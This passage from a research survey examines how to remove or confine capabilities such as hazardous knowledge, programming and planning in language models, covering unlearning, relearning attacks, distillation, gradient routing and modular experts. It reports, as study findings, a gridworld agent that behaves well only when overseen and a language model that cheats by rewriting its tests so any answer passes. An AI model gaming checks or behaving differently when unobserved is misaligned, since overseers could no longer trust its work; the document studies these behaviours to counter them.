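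By this account, unlearning should stop almost as soon as it does any harm, which limits how much it can remove. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that CIR makes relearning harder but does not fully prevent it. Adding a technique that targets directions in which the activations vary relatively little (their minor components) lowered post-relearning accuracy on hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity and Deeb and Roger's historical years. The methods are improving, but the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists guarantees of forgetting as an open problem.

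### Distilling the suppressed model into a new one

Lee and colleagues instead accept that unlearning only suppresses a capability, and propose discarding the old parameters afterwards. They first showed that better suppression would not be enough. They trained their bilingual model to copy the outputs of a model trained only on English, using both English and Korean text. The two models' outputs became almost identical, yet when both were retrained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A network that started from random parameters and learned to copy the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model.

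All three models behaved almost identically before the retraining, so the difference must have been in their parameters. The bilingual model had already learned Korean, and copying only required it to stop showing that knowledge in its outputs. The random network started with no knowledge of Korean to suppress.

Developers don't usually have a model that never saw the forget data, but they can use an unlearned model as the teacher instead. They suppress the capability with a method such as MaxEnt, then distil the unlearned model into a student with random parameters. If the capability is Korean, the teacher's probabilities on English text still contain a great deal of information about English, but its probabilities on Korean text are nearly uniform, so the student learns to be uncertain there and picks up almost no Korean. In principle, the student could still acquire some of the suppressed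 capability through subliminal learning. In some of the experiments, though, it relearned the capability about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data, so the teacher can have passed on little of it.

This also worked for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on all four operations and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. These are its scores before distillation:

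| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| After MaxEnt | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| After RMU | 61.5% | 6.8% |

Without distillation, a little retraining restored multiplication and division. Distillation made relearning much slower, although it helped less after RMU, probably because the RMU model was a worse teacher. It had kept more of the unwanted skill and lost more of the wanted one.

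Arithmetic is more like planning than a list of birth years is, because a model can apply it to sums it has never seen. But the multiplication problems used only numbers from 1 to 20, which gives 400 possible pairs, so the model could have memorised most of the answers as facts. Language models also seem to use partly separate neurons for each arithmetic operation, as an earlier section described, and different uses of planning may be much harder to separate. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether a model that can add could multiply by repeated addition, which it can do if it can work through enough steps.

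### What the extra training costs

A fresh student needs about as much training as the original model, which removes most of unlearning's advantage. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model, a method they call UNDO:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old model to replace. (This α is unrelated to the one in RMU.) At α = 0 the student is an exact copy, and when α and β are both 1 it is a new random network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 0.50 that receives noise of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the damage at this setting comes from shrinking the old parameters.

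The damage affects wanted and unwanted abilities alike. Distillation then repairs only what the teacher demonstrates, so it restores English but mostly not Korean. More damage slows relearning of the unwanted ability but takes longer to repair. For Korean, even a damage level of α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the process took 60–80% as much compute. That is modestly less compute than retraining, but far more than a hundred steps of fine-tuning. UNDO reduces labeling much more, since it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a label for every document.

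The results were weaker on a real general model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It consistently slowed relearning, but even with α at only 0.25, the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 55% to 49%. At 0.6 it fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and general knowledge. The researchers attribute the weaker results to too little repair. Their budget limited distillation to 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number Google used in pretraining, whereas their small models had needed 20–35% of their original training data at α = 0.6. A large developer could afford more, but nobody has shown that this would close the gap.

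### Attempts to remove programming

A few researchers have tried to remove a broader skill. Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, had a Llama model write its own answers to programming problems and trained a LoRA adapter on them. The adapter makes the model more inclined to program, so they subtracted it from the model's parameters instead of adding it. They then trained a second adapter on school mathematics and added that, to protect a related skill. These are the results, with RMU for comparison:

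| Method | Short programming problems solved | School mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| RMU | 20.6% | 74.6% |
| *Reveal and Release* | 0.3% | 65.1% |

The model lost nine points in mathematics even though Xie and colleagues had trained it on mathematics to prevent this. They still describe their result as forgetting that does not sacrifice unrelated skills. RMU did not reduce the model's mathematical ability, but it left almost a third of the programming ability in place. Neither result shows whether the method removed the ability to program or only suppressed it, because the tests did not include recovery training.

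*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) reports more selective results for programming, mathematics and several languages. Its best method usually cut the target skill by more than 80% and other abilities by less than 10%. The method records each neuron's typical range of activity on, say, programming problems. If the activity on a new prompt falls within all these ranges, the software replaces the model's answer with a message that the query is not valid. This may be a good filter for a public service, but it leaves the skill in the model's parameters.

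They also tried deleting neurons. Deleting the ones important for mathematics spared programming, but when they tried to remove programming and keep mathematics, deleting just 0.01% of neurons made the model produce nonsense. They think the two skills probably share neurons. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) describes this kind of pruning and adds that it works only when a dataset neatly captures the unwanted capability. It also leaves open whether pruning for code removes an understanding of programming or just the ability to handle prompts that look like code.

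### Reasoning as a casualty

Unlearning can unintentionally do serious damage to a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) tests RMU and NPO on models that write out their reasoning before answering. RMU seemed to remove hazardous knowledge from the final answers, but some of it still appeared in the reasoning. Both methods made the models worse at mathematics, and NPO reduced their scores to zero on every mathematics test. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar harm in models that handle images as well as text, including one method that made them repeat "wait" over and over.

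Researchers treat this damage as a fault to fix. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) avoids it by leaving the model's parameters unchanged. When a detector finds the first sentence in the model's written reasoning that reveals information it is meant to forget, the system inserts a learned list of numbers that steers the model away from the subject. The model continues to reason coherently, but it still has the knowledge.

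The closest experiment to unlearning reasoning itself is by Xu and colleagues, who used problems from a mathematical reasoning collection as the forget set for a Qwen model. They could not define a proper retain set, and they counted the model's scores on other mathematics tests as ability worth keeping. They wanted to study how forgetting works, not to produce a model that couldn't reason.

None of these groups tried to remove reasoning from one domain while preserving it in another. The collapses show that reasoning is easy to destroy everywhere, but a freight planner that cannot reason would be useless.

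### When unlearning is worth using

Unlearning is a sensible choice when a developer discovers late that a model has dangerous knowledge, can't afford to repeat pretraining, and offers the model only through its own service. Users then can't retrain the model, so suppressing the knowledge may be enough to stop casual misuse. But suppression can still fail. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people got hazardous information out of RMU models using only carefully written prompts.

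Unlearning alone offers very little protection when anyone can download a model's parameters. Distilling the model afterwards makes the unlearning much more credible. The best time to do this is when the developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. The developer has to pay to train the smaller model anyway, so suppressing the unwanted capability in the large model first adds little cost.

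## Confining planning skill itself

Most of the methods so far need examples of what the system should lack, and examples of planning are hard to collect because planning appears in so many kinds of text. A proof that reduces a theorem to two lemmas and a recipe that starts the dough before the filling both split up a goal, but a classifier would label the first as mathematics and the second as cooking.

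### Which documents teach a model to reason

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two language models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems, such as calculating a slope, and then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

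Measuring influence directly would mean retraining the model without each document in turn, so they estimated it:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here f is the log probability the model gives the answer, and L is its loss on the document. H describes how the slope of the overall training loss changes as the parameters move. Giving a document slightly more weight in training would move the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L, and the formula estimates how much this would raise the probability of the answer.

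For 55% of the factual questions, the smaller model's 500 most influential documents contained the answer. For the larger model, the figure was 30%. The top 500 almost never contained the answer to a mathematical problem, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with other slope problems that used different numbers. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, often in computer code. Individual documents usually mattered less for the mathematical problems than for the factual questions, and the models seemed to draw on a more general set of documents.

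Filtering out a skill is therefore a much bigger job than filtering out a fact. Removing the few documents that state a fact may be enough to keep it out, but a model can learn to calculate slopes from any of a large number of worked examples. Ruis and colleagues studied short problems and found shared influence only between problems of the same kind, so planning over many steps could be different.

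Developers could in principle use influence scores to label training data for a skill that nobody can define. They would score documents by how much they help a model with a set of planning problems, then filter or route the highest-scoring ones. But ranking all of a model's pretraining data for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining. The highest-scoring documents would probably include a lot of code and other text that the developer wants to keep. Cloud and colleagues call it an open problem to find practical ways of choosing which data to route for a broad capability.

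Reinforcement learning provides better labels, because the developer sets the tasks and knows which are about freight. But by then a language model has already learned much of its reasoning from pretraining, as the hybrid models described earlier suggest.

### Where planning would settle

The network's layout would be a problem even with perfect labels for each subject. In GRAM, the always-on core can learn to plan from general text, so planning would probably survive even if every module were deleted.

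That is an inference from the design, because Roland and colleagues tested how well their models predicted text, not how well they planned. Their results on deadline stories are consistent with it, but switching off every module and giving the model planning problems would be a more direct test.

*Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) offers some support from mixture-of-experts models that were not trained with removable modules. It identifies experts associated with deliberate reasoning, reports that strengthening them also worked in other scientific domains, and concludes that they have a general function. However, strengthening an expert doesn't show that the model needs it, and scientific subjects have more in common with one another than freight has with cookery.

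Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, give a reason to doubt that general skill has one location. They studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, plus one that is always on. Before switching anything off, they chose six groups of 16 experts that they expected to serve Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, programming and general questions. They counted a group as a module if switching it off hurt its own subject more than switching off random experts did, and at least three times as much as it hurt any other subject in the comparison.

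Only the Arabic group passed the strictest statistical rule. Switching that group off raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49, with much less effect on other languages. Switching off the mathematics group lowered the score on a mathematics test by 16 percentage points, but it also lowered the score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by 11. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the drops amount to about four and nine questions. Mathematics looked more separate in other measurements, which did not require the model to work through a problem.

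Salomone and colleagues also switched off up to 32 of the experts that the model used most widely across subjects. The score on the broad test fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse, so the remaining parts, including the attention heads and the always-on expert, must have been able to do much of the same work. This is evidence against a small, indispensable set of general experts, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to delete general skill, because if many parts can do the same job, deleting a few leaves the ability in place. The researchers did not test the experts behind long tasks that require the model to act.

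### Separating goals in a small gridworld

In the closest published experiment to routing a kind of planning, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple game on a 5 × 5 grid, with a diamond in one square and a ghost in another. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond and avoid the ghost, but the training program could often detect only that it had reached one of them, not which.

At the start of each game, each of the two squares was independently placed under oversight with a fixed probability. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when someone was checking. One agent was penalized for reaching a ghost under oversight and rewarded for reaching either square in any other case. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to visit nearby ghosts that were not under oversight.

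For gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues built a network with two experts and a gate:

output = g × diamond expert + (1 − g) × ghost expert

The gate, g, was a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculated from the position. The agent earned the same reward for reaching a diamond or a ghost under oversight. If it reached a diamond under oversight, only the diamond expert learned from that game, and if it reached a ghost, only the ghost expert did. The gate also learned to choose the matching expert. In games where the program couldn't detect which square the agent had reached, both experts could learn. After training, the researchers set g to 1, which switched off the ghost expert.

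The resulting agent went to diamonds even when neither square was under oversight. It had some success with an oversight probability of 1%, and at 5% it did about as well as the other methods did at 30%. Training only on games with a known outcome did not work well below 40%, no matter how long it lasted. The routed agent benefited from absorption, because labels for a few games also helped sort what it learned from the rest.

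This experiment separated the agent's goals but did not confine navigation to one expert. Both experts received the whole grid and had their own layers, so each could learn to find a route. With the ghost expert off, the agent almost never set out for a ghost, but it would walk onto one on the shortest path to a diamond. It could still navigate, and it had not learned to go around ghosts. A little retraining would probably teach the diamond expert to seek ghosts, because the moves needed to reach a square don't depend on what is in it. Training an untrained network on the same task would show how much the diamond expert's earlier training helped.

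Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability from a disposition in much the same way. A capability includes the processing needed to find a square and work out the shortest path to it, while a disposition determines which available path the agent takes. They expect dispositions to be easier to route, because two behaviours can require the same capability. For example, a cybersecurity researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills. Cloud and colleagues warn, however, that further training could change the remaining agent's disposition. An agent that no longer tends to plan break-ins is safer than one that does, but it is not a narrow system if it can still plan them.

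*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* reports a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and submit its solution with a program that tested it. It could cheat by rewriting the test so any answer passed. A monitor caught this kind of cheating but not two other kinds. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training on it updated only a removable set of added neurons.

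The model cheated often by the end of training, but deleting those neurons reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. When tested on a version where cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers instead penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to another kind and used it in about 26% of attempts.

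Here too, the deletion removed a habit but not the underlying ability. The original parameters stayed frozen throughout, and a model that can write a proper test can surely write one that always passes. This is the right outcome for a developer who wants an honest programmer, but it doesn't solve the main problem for one who wants a system that can plan only freight.

### Modules for kinds of reasoning

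Another approach is to divide a model by the kind of thinking a task requires. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts inspired by networks in the human brain. One is for language, one for logic and one for social reasoning. The fourth, called "world", is based on a network that people use to recall memories, imagine the future and follow long stories.

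The researchers first trained the experts on a small set of examples labelled by kind of thinking, then trained a router to choose among them for each token. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole model on a large collection of instructions. Most of the data therefore needed no labels, and the experts still kept their specialities. The router sent arithmetic mainly to the logic expert and questions about people's feelings to the social one.

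*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) reports that, in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. On two broader collections of questions, some groups depended mainly on one expert and others on several. An earlier version of the paper leaves the language expert out of the main comparison because removing it badly hurt performance on every test.

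This shows that a little labelled data can push different kinds of reasoning into different parts of a model, but removing an expert may not remove its kind of reasoning permanently. All four experts came from the same pretrained model, so the other three may have kept some mathematical ability that retraining could bring out.

Building a freight planner also requires dividing the model by subject, and these modules divide it by skill. None of the four is for planning, which would presumably need at least logic and the ability to imagine future events. Even if a fifth expert did all the planning, the model would use it for freight, meals and laboratory work, so deleting it would remove the skill from all three. To confine planning to freight, the developer would have to separate freight planning from other planning within that expert.

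Han and colleagues, who found partly separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning in ordinary models, did not include planning among their four domains either. They found that ablating the neurons for physical reasoning led a model to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. A developer may therefore be able to damage one kind of reasoning without damaging language, but this does not show that a developer could remove that kind of reasoning for some uses and keep it for others.

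### Separating reasoning from facts

Some researchers want to separate reasoning from knowledge. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes attempts to do this through a model's outputs, for example by training it to mark which steps recall a fact and which draw a conclusion, or by prompting it to use fast or slow thinking. These methods organise what the model writes, but they don't put reasoning into parameters that a developer could delete.

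*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a much sharper separation inside the model. It tests syllogisms, which are short arguments such as "all cats are animals, all animals breathe, so all cats breathe". The method selects one or two directions in the activations at a particular layer, then either keeps only those directions or removes them:

kept: h′ = UUᵀh

removed: h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h

The columns of U are the chosen directions, and I is the matrix that leaves h unchanged. With one direction, the second formula is the same as the one used in an earlier section to remove the chemistry direction.

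Removing two directions at layer 22 of a Qwen model, or one at layer 21 of a Gemma model, reduced accuracy on syllogisms to the level of guessing. The models' predictions of how other text would continue hardly changed. Keeping only those directions left accuracy on syllogisms nearly normal but badly disrupted the predictions.

One or two directions may be too few to contain the reasoning itself. They might carry only the verdict on whether an argument is valid, which earlier layers have already worked out. Removing them would then delete the verdict but leave the reasoning intact. A plan can't be reduced to a single verdict, because the model has to keep track of goals, resources and completed steps. The experiment also separates logic from text prediction, so it doesn't show whether logic about freight can be separated from logic about anything else.

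A model's knowledge may be tied to the tasks it is used for. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that a model often learned to use a fact in one task without learning to use it in another. Different sets of parameters supported different tasks involving the same fact. If planning worked like this, a model might learn partly separate ways of planning for different domains, which would make planning skill easier to confine. But a model could store facts in this way and still use one general method to decide what to do with them.

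Even a perfect separation of reasoning from facts might reduce safety. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, which did well on mathematics tests and reasonably well on a test of broader knowledge. The paper proposes that future systems combine a small core for computation, planning and carrying out tasks with a separate store of facts, which the model does not yet have.

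A design like that could save a great deal of training, and its operator could easily remove the virology from the store. But it is nearly the opposite of what a developer needs for confining planning, because its core would be a planner built to work with whatever facts it receives. Anyone who could replace the store with a virology textbook would remove the only restriction.

### What removing shared planning would cost

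The trade-off depends on how much of the wanted planning uses the same computation as the unwanted planning. Suppose a model scores 1 on both freight and glassworks planning, where 0 is the score of a system that was never taught to plan. In each case, a fraction s of the score comes from shared computation and the rest from computation specific to the domain. Deleting everything specific to the glassworks leaves a glassworks score of s. To lower it further, to some limit t, the developer has to remove s − t from the shared part, which leaves

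freight score = 1 − (s − t)

If the limit is 0.1, a shared fraction of 0.2 still leaves the freight score at 0.9, but a shared fraction of 0.9 lowers it to 0.2, which makes the planner useless. Real abilities won't add up this neatly. The damage could be worse on a long task, because one forgotten goal can ruin the whole plan.

The developer could retrain the damaged model on freight, but this might also restore the shared computation. Training rewards good freight plans, and the easiest way to produce them may be to rebuild a general method that is still partly intact. The developer would then have to repeat the glassworks test.

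One way to avoid the trade-off would be to give freight its own planner from the start, much as each gridworld expert had its own navigation layers. The freight planner could then still work after the other planner was deleted. This would take extra parameters, and the freight planner would have to learn from freight alone what an ordinary model learns from planning in many domains. It might also learn a method that works in every domain, and then having separate parameters would not make it narrow.

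### An experiment nobody seems to have done

None of these experiments tries to keep planning in one domain while removing it from the rest. Researchers could start with a small language model that has a core, a module for freight plans and a module for all other plans. They could avoid most of the labelling problem by writing a program that generates problems and solutions in a hundred invented settings and labels each plan. The core would learn to read from simple text that contains as little planning as possible.

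On freight plans, the core and the freight module would make the predictions, but only the freight module would learn. The other module would stay off so that freight planning could not come to depend on it. On all other plans, the core and the other module would make the predictions, and only the other module would learn. The researchers would then delete the other module and give the model the freight and glassworks tests described earlier, including the handbook and the brief retraining on other settings.

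The researchers would need three comparison models of the same size: one trained on every plan in the ordinary way, one trained only on the freight plans, and one trained on no plans. Comparison with the second would show whether routing achieves anything that leaving out the other plans would not. It might well not when every plan has a label. The researchers could then remove half the labels to see whether absorption works for a skill as it does for a subject.

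If the model still plans well in the glassworks, the researchers should switch off the freight module too. If the glassworks plans remain good, the core has learned to plan, perhaps from examples that the researchers overlooked, and better labels or stricter routing might help. If the plans fail, the freight module was producing them, which would mean that practice with freight alone had taught it a more general skill, a problem that better labels wouldn't fix.
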